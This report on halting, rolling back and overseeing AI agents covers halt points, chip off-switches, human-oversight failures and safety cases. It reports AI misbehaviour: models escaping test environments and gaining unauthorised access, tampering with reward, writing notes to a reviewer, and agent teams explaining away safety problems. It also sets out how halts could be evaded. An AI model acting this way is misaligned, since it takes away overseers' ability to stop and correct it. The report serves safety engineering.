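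Some limits work without any judgement about meaning. Suppose an agent can pay out €1,000 a minute, and staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault and another 5 to cancel its access. The firm could lose €25,000 before the agent is stopped. If the bank refuses to release more than €5,000 a day, the loss that day can't exceed €5,000, however the agent divides up the payments. This works because the bank can count money, but nobody can set a similar cap on the damage from one email that discloses a trade secret.

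Agents can also drift towards a violation through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If an agent takes one step a second, software would have time to block the next action, but a person would barely have time to read the warning. Some warnings will come later, because 3.7 steps is an average.

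### Where to halt an agent

An agent usually consists of a model, a program that calls the model and carries out its instructions, and the tools and accounts the program uses. These parts may run on computers owned by several companies. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent.

| Place | What a halt there does | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
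| Model | Ends new output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Tool access | Blocks an account or service | The program may retry or find another tool | Firm using the agent |
| Program's server | Shuts down the program | The program may start again elsewhere | Firm using the agent, or its cloud company |
| Model's servers | Stop the model answering requests | The program and any tool calls under way | Model provider |
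| Chips | Withholds computing power | Copies on other chips | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Shuts down the local equipment | Effects on other systems | Utility or data centre |

None of these halts undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. Those effects last until someone reverses them, and cutting the power can make that harder because it may corrupt the logs that show what happened. The Hugging Face intrusion also revealed a place missing from the list, the shared software store through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. Closing such a channel could stop agents from coordinating, though it would not stop any single agent.

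Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) make a similar division into "intervention levels" in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They add that a halt can be narrow or broad at each level. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader halts tend to disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

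They recommend matching the halt to the incident. Responders need to know where the incident comes from, which halt would end it with the least disruption, who controls that halt and how to check that it has worked. Blocking an account or a network address may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader halts at once, because responders can't start with a narrow one unless they know where the agent is.

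A firm might first cancel the invoice agent's bank credentials, which would also stop any copies that use them. It could then shut down the program, cancel scheduled payments and ask the bank to recover recent ones. Switching off the model first would be slower if another company runs it, and would let the program finish the instructions it already had. The firm would still have to confirm that no other account or automatic restart could start the agent again.

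It is best to halt an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company installed in its testing environments that summer, in response to incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, so nothing outside the test needs repair. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

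This kind of halt works only where a company installs it, and only against attempts that the classifier detects. Anthropic had been improving its security since April but had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The July incidents happened in an outside organisation's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

Developers also can't halt other people's copies of an open model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how widely AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible.

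### Chips that need permission to run

A halt built into the chips could stop a model even if nobody knew where it was running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Someone could block an "off" signal by shielding a stolen chip or keeping it offline, but doing this to one of the proposed chips would also block the permission it needs to keep running.

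Petrie proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, with every block controlling an essential part of the chip's work. A block starts with an allowance of zero operations. To get more, it generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. Each signature matches only one random number, so nobody can reuse an old one. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

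Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The weak points are mostly outside the chip. Anyone who stole the secret key could authorise any number of chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it could permanently disable every chip. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. Flaws in the blocks could also stop legitimate work.

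Choosing how long each permission lasts requires a difficult compromise. Petrie suggests permissions that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and chips with fresh permissions might have kept running throughout. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, told Hall that chips could require a message every minute. That would stop a dangerous system much sooner, but even a short network failure could stop a hospital's software.

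This is close to a category 0 stop under the machinery standard. The chip would stop working mid-task, whether or not the system had reached a safe state, and would halt its other work along with any dangerous agent. Petrie suggests that later versions could authorise only particular models or tasks.

Such off-switches are not available yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies them as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It cites an estimate that similar on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to be present in enough chips. Even if work started immediately, the process would therefore take five and a half to eight years, and many older chips could remain in use without the controls.

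Cloud companies can already refuse service to a customer or suspend an account, and Ansari rates this measure as ready to use. But customers can move to another provider or buy their own chips, so cutting them off works best when they have not prepared for it. For the next several years, stopping a system from outside will depend mostly on controls over accounts, networks and servers.

### Undoing what the system has learned

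Halting a system leaves what it has learned in its weights, as happened when OpenAI halted its hacking tests and then restarted them in July. Developers can stop further learning, return to an earlier version, and isolate anything that might pass dangerous behavior on to a later version.

Stopping further learning is the least disruptive option, because customers can keep using the current version. It keeps training from strengthening the habit but does not remove it. It would suit a fairly harmless fault, such as Composer's needless questions, but a model that had learned to break into other computers would also have to come out of service.

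Returning to an earlier version requires a checkpoint from before the fault. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of its model Mythos Preview in February 2026, while training it by reinforcement learning. Staff had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a behavior it had apparently carried over from tasks that did. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers.

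Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that did not yet have these habits. It also changed the training environments, the simulated tasks in which the model practises, because the same rewards would probably have taught the model the same habits again. The rollback lost relatively little work because staff noticed the problem within days. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not discover a tendency to cheat until late in training, when going back would have meant losing much more work.

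A model that learns after release can go through many versions in a few days. At one new version every five hours, Cursor would produce about 14 in three days. If staff then discovered a bad habit and had a reliable test for it, they could find the first bad version in about four tests by testing a version from the middle of the range, discarding the half that could not contain the first bad one, and repeating. This works only if the company has kept every version and the habit never disappears once the model has learned it. Restoring the last good version would also remove any useful improvements made after it.

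An Anthropic experiment provides some evidence that bad training causes such behaviour and that an earlier checkpoint can show less of it. The company trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training misbehaved less. Because the tests were simulated and the bad training was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show that developers will always notice a fault while a clean checkpoint still exists.

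Finding the faulty environments was harder than restoring the model. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Each flagged environment returned to training only after someone had fixed it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents.

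An earlier set of weights can also adopt the faulty system's behavior from material that system left behind. Agents may save notes, code or instructions for later use, and cheating spread through Vaid's teams in a shared file without any change to the weights. Developers therefore have to isolate an agent's memory and shared files as well. They can keep copies for investigators in storage that no running agent can reach.

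Training data needs the same treatment. A company that trains its next model on conversations or code produced by a faulty one may pass on the fault. Manheim suggests holding back suspicious data until someone has reviewed it, which would help provided the company records which model produced each item and when.

Successor models are harder to contain because a company may create many from the same weights, for different products or experiments. Removing the public version does not remove the others, and OpenAI missed one version when it shut down its models in July. To avoid this, a company needs a current list of every model that started from the suspect weights or trained on their output, and of every computer where those models can run.

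## Can people decide to stop it well enough and soon enough?

People can often stop a machine in time if they have minutes to think and have practised what to do. They do much worse when they have only seconds, or when the machine has worked so well for so long that nobody is really watching it. In the University of York post, McDermid says a useful override requires time, knowledge and skill, and a person can easily lack any of them.

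A clerk who watches an agent's outgoing payments and can freeze the account has time to step in only if each payment waits long enough for someone to read it. The clerk also needs to know what a false invoice looks like. McDermid adds knowledge of the system's limits, the consequences of stepping in and the surroundings, because an action that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another. Skill comes from practice, and a clerk who has never frozen the account may need ten minutes to find out how while the payments continue.

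### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a person sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last few seconds.

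| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian, but keeps changing its classification of her and never predicts her path correctly |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a crash is imminent and holds back its brakes for one second, so that the operator can take over |
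| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have prevented the crash, but the operator had about one second. When the software's one-second delay ended, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had designed it to do so only when braking could prevent a crash, and by then braking could only have made the crash less severe.

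The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, on a route Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. Research in settings from air traffic control to industrial plants has found the same effect, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

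Suppose a clerk checks 200 payments a day and one in 10,000 is bad. The clerk will see a bad payment about once every 50 working days. On the other days the checks find nothing, which makes it harder to believe they matter. An improvement that made bad payments ten times rarer would lengthen the wait to 500 working days, or about two years.

Knowing about the problem is not enough to prevent it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had been testing the company's Autopilot. McNeill became so comfortable that he missed motorway exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls", and he admitted this was not a recommended use.

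Whatever the operator's legal liability, Uber had made her attention almost the only protection left. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed markedly before hitting it. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

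When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second operator back and changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's automatic braking could stay enabled. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These changes make it easier for operators to stay attentive and make the car less dependent on their attention.

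### Too much trust and too little

People can also make bad decisions while paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in severe cases despite contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. They cite a case that did not involve AI, in which trust in the British Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran Post Office branches, despite substantial evidence against the software.

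*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. The second result is more worrying for oversight because it suggests that a reviewer can do worse with an AI system's answer than without it.

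*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how 36 people oversaw work by AI agents. Some of the work contained silent defects (faults that cause no visible error). The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they found the defects varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

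This is a problem for any rule that relies on people to intervene when they feel unsure, because these participants felt no less sure on the tasks where they missed more. It also means that a log of tests run and files opened is weak evidence of oversight. With only 36 participants, the study is too small to give a reliable failure rate for other kinds of work. But the difference between checking and checking the right thing probably matters well beyond code. For example, a clerk who only checks that invoices add up won't catch one from a supplier that doesn't exist.

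The opposite error is to overrule a machine that is right. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) illustrates both errors with an invented air traffic control system in which an AI recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. The controller can't understand the recommendation in the time available and may accept it anyway. After several such experiences, the controller may start ignoring the system, even when it is right. Because both errors arise from the controller's inability to understand the recommendation in time, telling controllers to trust the system more or less would only replace one error with the other.

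Even an attentive supervisor can easily do more harm by overruling a machine when it is right than they prevent by catching its mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A supervisor catches 8 of the 10 but also overrules 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. The number of errors rises from 10 to 22. To reduce errors overall, the supervisor would have to overrule fewer than 8 correct recommendations, which is less than 1% of them. The comparison changes if some errors are more serious than others. A supervisor who prevents one fatal mistake but causes 20 short delays is still worth having.

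### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes were paying attention but lacked the knowledge they needed. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software shortly after take-off, and 346 people died.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says that Boeing expected pilots to deal with any MCAS malfunction, although most of them did not know it existed. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the situation "catastrophic". Boeing did not share that result with the regulator, its customers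 or the pilots.

Boeing's simulator tests also made the problem easier than it was in flight. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, but not the sensor fault that could cause that movement. On the real flights, the same fault also shook the captain's control column and produced warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to solve first.

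The aircraft had an override, two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A crew had used them on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, when it had the same fault. The captain switched the motor off, then on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The pilots adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

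On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. Using them a little earlier would have been enough, but the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their controls and could barely hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the stabiliser motor appears to have had power again, and MCAS soon pushed the nose down once more.

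In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed it knew how quickly pilots would respond. The two accident crews and the crew that survived each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. A developer who relies on a person to stop an AI system needs to measure how that person responds amid the alarms and confusion that a real failure would cause.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

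A delay in stopping a system can be expensive even when a person has more than seconds to act. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American broker, cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. The old code on that server no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The software did not learn, but it repeated a harmful action much faster than anyone could undo it, which is what people fear from a fast agent.

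The harm in such a case is roughly:

harm per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The first row of the table shows what happened. The other rows show what Knight would have lost at the same rate if the delay had been different, using delays invented for illustration.

| Response | Minutes | Loss |
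|---|---|---|
| Knight's actual response | 45 | $460 million |
| Staff notice in 1 minute, debate for 10 and disconnect in 1 | 12 | $123 million |
| Staff notice in 1 minute, follow a written rule in 1 and disconnect in 1 | 3 | $31 million |
| An automatic limit disconnects the software after 5 seconds | 0.08 | $0.9 million |

Senior staff at Knight saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay came after detection. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for guiding staff through a serious incident and had not clearly told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology staff looked for the cause while the software was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the losses grow faster.

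They needed to know the cause to repair the system, but not to disconnect it, because a decision to stop requires only enough evidence of harm. The $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares would have served as a trigger, but Knight had not linked it to any control that would block orders. The main monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

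Knight also had an earlier chance to prevent the loss altogether. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The system had detected the fault, but no one received the information in a form that called for a decision.

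### How likely must the danger be?

Staff who wait for certainty will usually stop too late, but they can't stop for every odd email either. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm if it is, r the share of that harm that a stop would avert, and C the cost of stopping. If they let the system run, the expected loss is p × H. If they stop it, they pay C and still suffer whatever harm the stop comes too late to avert, so the expected loss is C + p × H × (1 − r). Stopping is the better choice when:

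p × H × r > C

If a system might cause $500 million in harm and a stop costing $5 million would avert 80% of it, stopping is worth the cost when the probability of harm exceeds 5/(500 × 0.8), or 1.25%. Above that threshold, staff should stop the system even if they think the danger is very probably not real.

When the chance that a stop is needed is exactly 1.25%, 79 out of 80 stops turn out to have been unnecessary, at $5 million each. Each was a reasonable decision, but a manager who sees only the results will conclude that whoever ordered them panics. An organisation that wants people to stop systems at the right threshold has to judge them on the evidence they had at the time.

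A quick check can sometimes be better than either choice. Suppose that the $500 million of harm builds up evenly over 45 minutes and that nine minutes have passed, so a stop now would avert 80% of it. Staff could spend five more minutes finding out for certain whether the danger is real. If it is, those minutes cost $55.6 million. If it isn't, they save the $5 million that a needless stop would have cost. Checking first is better when:

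p × 55.6 < (1 − p) × 5

This holds when p is below about 8%. Staff should therefore check first if p is 3%, but stop first and investigate afterwards if it is 30%. This assumes the check is conclusive, which is optimistic, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran many inconclusive checks.

Delay also raises the threshold for stopping. After 40 of the 45 minutes, a stop can avert only a ninth of the harm, so the danger would have to be at least 9% likely to justify stopping. Someone who has waited too long may be right that stopping is no longer worthwhile, even though it would have been at the start.

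The hardest number to estimate in the formula is p. Brokers have some experience of faulty trading software, but nobody has a record of how often an AI agent with an improvised message board goes on to attack another company. The calculation is still useful because it shows how precise the estimate has to be. If the threshold is 1.25%, staff don't need to know whether the probability is 5% or 50% before they act, though the difference may determine whether they have time for a check.

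### What stopping costs

The threshold rises in proportion to the cost of stopping. With the same $500 million of possible harm and the same 80% averted, invented costs give these results:

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can do the work another way | $1 million | 0.25% |
| Original example | $5 million | 1.25% |
| Customers have no alternative for several days | $50 million | 12.5% |
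| The stop itself endangers people or equipment | $200 million | 50% |

Wrongful stops interrupt service, and people respond less readily to an alarm that has often been false. Engineers may also weaken a safeguard to avoid false alarms. Uber programmed its car to delay braking for one second, partly so that a mistaken detection could correct itself. In the Tempe crash, the car delayed braking even though the detection was correct.

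Dependence on an AI system also makes switching it off more disruptive. Once a firm's staff have forgotten how to work without the system, the firm needs much stronger evidence to justify switching it off, even though the system may be no more dangerous than before. Staff who are out of practice are also worse at recognising faults, so they are likely to find that evidence later.

The person or company deciding may also face different costs from everyone else. If a company would bear only a tenth of the $500 million harm but the whole $5 million cost of a stop, its threshold is 12.5%, ten times the right one for society. Competition widens the gap, because customers who leave during a shutdown may not return. This arithmetic underlies Vermeer's point in Hall's article that incentives to use a kill switch are weak.

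Competitive pressure can also weaken an override long before anyone needs it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. A company in that position has reason to assume that people will react quickly, because assuming a slower reaction means redesigning the product.

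Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies must decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong, and that without the right policies they have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown ordered for safety reasons could disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations that use AI to prepare for one. They could keep a second supplier, a simpler program or a manual procedure as a backup, and test it by occasionally switching the main system off for an hour.

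Such preparation can look wasteful in a year when nothing goes wrong. Suppose it reduces a firm's cost of stopping from $50 million to $5 million, and each alarm has a 5% chance of signaling real danger. Without the preparation, the firm is right to let the system run, at an expected loss of $25 million. With it, the firm stops the system and expects to lose $10 million: $5 million from stopping, and another $5 million from the 20% of expected harm that the stop comes too late to prevent. The preparation is therefore worth $15 million per alarm, even though most alarms will be false.

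### If people make poor supervisors

Many laws and policies still depend on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, because they rely too much on the machine and often make the result worse when they overrule it. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person appears to be checking them, so vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for the harm.

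Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for agents that plan and act over long tasks.

Green's evidence is strongest against policies that have officials review one recommendation after another, such as scores for defendants or benefit claimants. Halting a system that is visibly out of control is a different task, and people sometimes do it well, as the first Lion Air crew did. Green's warning about false reassurance applies more directly to halting systems. Uber's safety strategy relied on an attentive operator, which may have made it easier to accept a car with its emergency braking switched off.

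One reply is to keep human review but test whether it works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail like any other. Heavy workloads, missing information and a badly placed approval step can weaken it, so developers should test its timing and effectiveness. Boeing's ten-second simulator result came from a test of this kind, and it would have been valuable if the company had acted on it.

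Another reply is to have the machine stop and then call a person. The person decides whether to restart it, usually with more time and without harm building up. Knight already had this arrangement in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss, but it had not extended the arrangement to the software that failed.

Stopping first also changes what happens when nobody is sure whether to continue. OpenAI's hacking test kept running by default after the alert of 27 June 2026. If the test had paused automatically, someone would have needed a reason to continue it. Staff might still have restarted it, but they would have had to take responsibility for doing so.

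An automatic pause can be short, which makes it cheap. If it costs $50,000, the threshold in the $500 million example falls to about 0.01%, so many false alarms are acceptable. The argument fails for systems that are dangerous to pause, which need an automatic fallback instead. It also fails if staff approve every restart by reflex, because automation bias can affect that decision too.

### A named person in charge

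Even a clear alarm is of little use if everyone who sees it assumes someone else will respond. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it may affect AI agents as well as people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers and all nine ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents had 400 invented patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. To meet the first goal, the program had to treat at least 27 of those 28. At $4,000 per treatment, that would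 cost an average of $1,080 across the 100 patients, even if the program treated no one else. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times and scored safety as the share of sepsis cases caught. Teams of Mythos Preview agents scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent with the same model. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole program, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they found.

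Reviews by other agents did not close the gap, and a group chat partly closed it for only two of the models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not work, and neither did having the programmers report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these measures brought the teams back to about the level of single agents. A lead without the written requirements worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two.

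The safety lead was an AI agent, and nobody in the experiment had to stop anything, so the result is only indirect evidence about human organisations. But it fits what happened at Uber, whose self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager before the Tempe crash. Its head of operations did the job as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the remedy's success to combining awareness of the goal with the authority to pursue it. A human equivalent would be one named person on each shift who may halt the system without asking permission, and a written list of the conditions that require a halt. The Tempe crash shows that relying on one person's attention can fail, so a second person or an automatic monitor should also watch the system, but the named person should still make the decision.

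### Deciding before the system runs

None of these measures helps if the harm is done before a person can react. The main control is then the decision to put the system into service. McDermid adds in the University of York post that people need more confidence in a system beforehand if they can do less while it operates. After a fault, a self-driving car may need to run safely for only a few tens of seconds to reach the side of the road, but a ship may need to keep going for several days to reach port, and its owners have to be confident that it can.

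People can also limit in advance how fast a system can do harm. If a firm can tolerate a loss of $2 million and its staff need ten minutes to detect a fault, decide what to do and act, the system should not be able to lose more than $200,000 a minute. Knight's software lost money about 50 times as fast. If a system could lose money faster than the limit, the firm can slow it down, give it less to spend or install an automatic limit. A firm that can do none of these cannot realistically supervise the system and should not present its staff as a safeguard.

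Green proposes a similar shift for governments, from oversight by individual officials to oversight by institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. People would have weeks instead of seconds to make the main decision, and the agency would be accountable for relying on a supervisor who was never likely to succeed.

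The proposal is slow, which is an advantage for a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend but a problem for one that keeps learning. A public body could not review a model that changes every five hours, but it could approve limits that stay fixed as the model changes, such as how much the system may spend, which accounts it may use and how quickly someone must be able to stop it.

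## How can safe failure be demonstrated?

Developers can demonstrate safe failure only for the version and conditions they have tested, and they can show only that the failure rate is below some level. They need to show that someone or something detects the danger, that the stop works, that it leaves the system in a safe state, and that nobody restarts the system before dealing with the cause. OpenAI did not meet the last requirement when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 without changing the agents.

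### The safety case

A safety case begins with a claim about a system in a stated use and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, makes one before it releases a new configuration of its driving software. The case describes the system, the methods and metrics Waymo used to validate it, and the results.

The main claim for the invoice agent might be that a fault will cost the firm no more than €5,000 and leave its books correct. The bank's limit of €5,000 a day supports this only if the firm notices the fault on the first day, so the case needs several smaller claims.

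| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm detects bad payments within 20 minutes | Staff plant false invoices and time the alarm | Real false invoices look different from the planted ones |
| Cancelling the agent's bank credentials ends all payments | Staff cancel them repeatedly during normal work | The agent has a second set of credentials that nobody listed |
| The books are correct after a stop | Staff stop the agent at random moments and compare its records with the bank's | A payment was still in transit when staff compared the records |
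| The agent restarts only after a repair | Staff try to restart it without permission and fail | A server restarts it automatically after a power cut |

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may neglect the third column. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

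Learned behaviour makes a safety case harder to write. Alves and colleagues explain that aviation regulators' guidance was designed for deterministic systems with limited automation. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write down the behaviour they want as explicit logic, so they also lack a complete specification to test against. A stop is easier to specify. A firm can state that no payment may leave its account more than five seconds after a stop, even though it can't list every good decision an invoice agent might make.

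### Finding the ways a stop can fail

Engineers can't test for a failure they haven't thought of. Older methods, such as fault trees, trace accidents to broken parts. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also finds accidents in which every part works as designed, such as when a correct alarm reaches the right person too late.

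Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their composite AI company, whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The analysis went as follows:

1. They listed six unacceptable losses, including the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.
2. They identified eight hazards, or states of the system that could lead to those losses. One is that the safeguards don't match the model's abilities or autonomy.
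3. They turned each hazard into constraints. The company must prevent such a mismatch. If one occurs anyway, the company must detect it and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.
4. They mapped who controls what. A safety team, the software engineers and the agent each give commands, and feedback returns from whatever they control.
5. They looked for unsafe commands. In one, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced something harmful.
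6. They worked out how each unsafe command could come about. The safety team might see the need for a stop but lose time to the company's decision procedure, or the warning might wait in a queue and never reach the team.

Knight Capital had both problems in 2012, with unread warnings and no clear rule for disconnecting its software.

Carlucci and colleagues count a company as having lost control if it can't halt or reverse an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Rollback therefore needs the same analysis as stopping. STPA considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The late stop below comes from Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, and the other entries are illustrations for the same kind of coding agent.

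| How the command is unsafe | Stopping the agent | Rolling back its changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff don't read the alert | Nobody kept a clean version |
| It causes harm itself | The agent halts halfway through moving a database | The rollback removes a security fix along with the fault |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent has already produced harmful code | Staff roll back before they stop the agent, which makes the same change again |
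| It ends too soon | A server automatically restarts the agent | Staff restore the main program but not the copies |

Each entry leads to a constraint that engineers can test. For example, staff must confirm that every copy of the agent has stopped before they begin a rollback, and no server may restart a copy without permission. To test the first, a team could start ten copies, hide one from the usual list and see whether staff begin the rollback while it is still running.

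STPA identifies hazards but does not estimate how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they found because that would require incident histories and other operating data that AI companies don't publish. They also accept that other analysts could reasonably draw the system differently and find other hazards. They used a language model to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. STPA helps engineers decide what to test, but they need trials to find out how often the system fails.

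### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a stop fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

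If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Engineers need 299 clean trials to show that it is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total to support the claim that the stop fails less than 1% of the time. They can't avoid this by repeating the 299-trial series until one has no failures. A stop that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials, so a team that ran the series 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one series with no failures.

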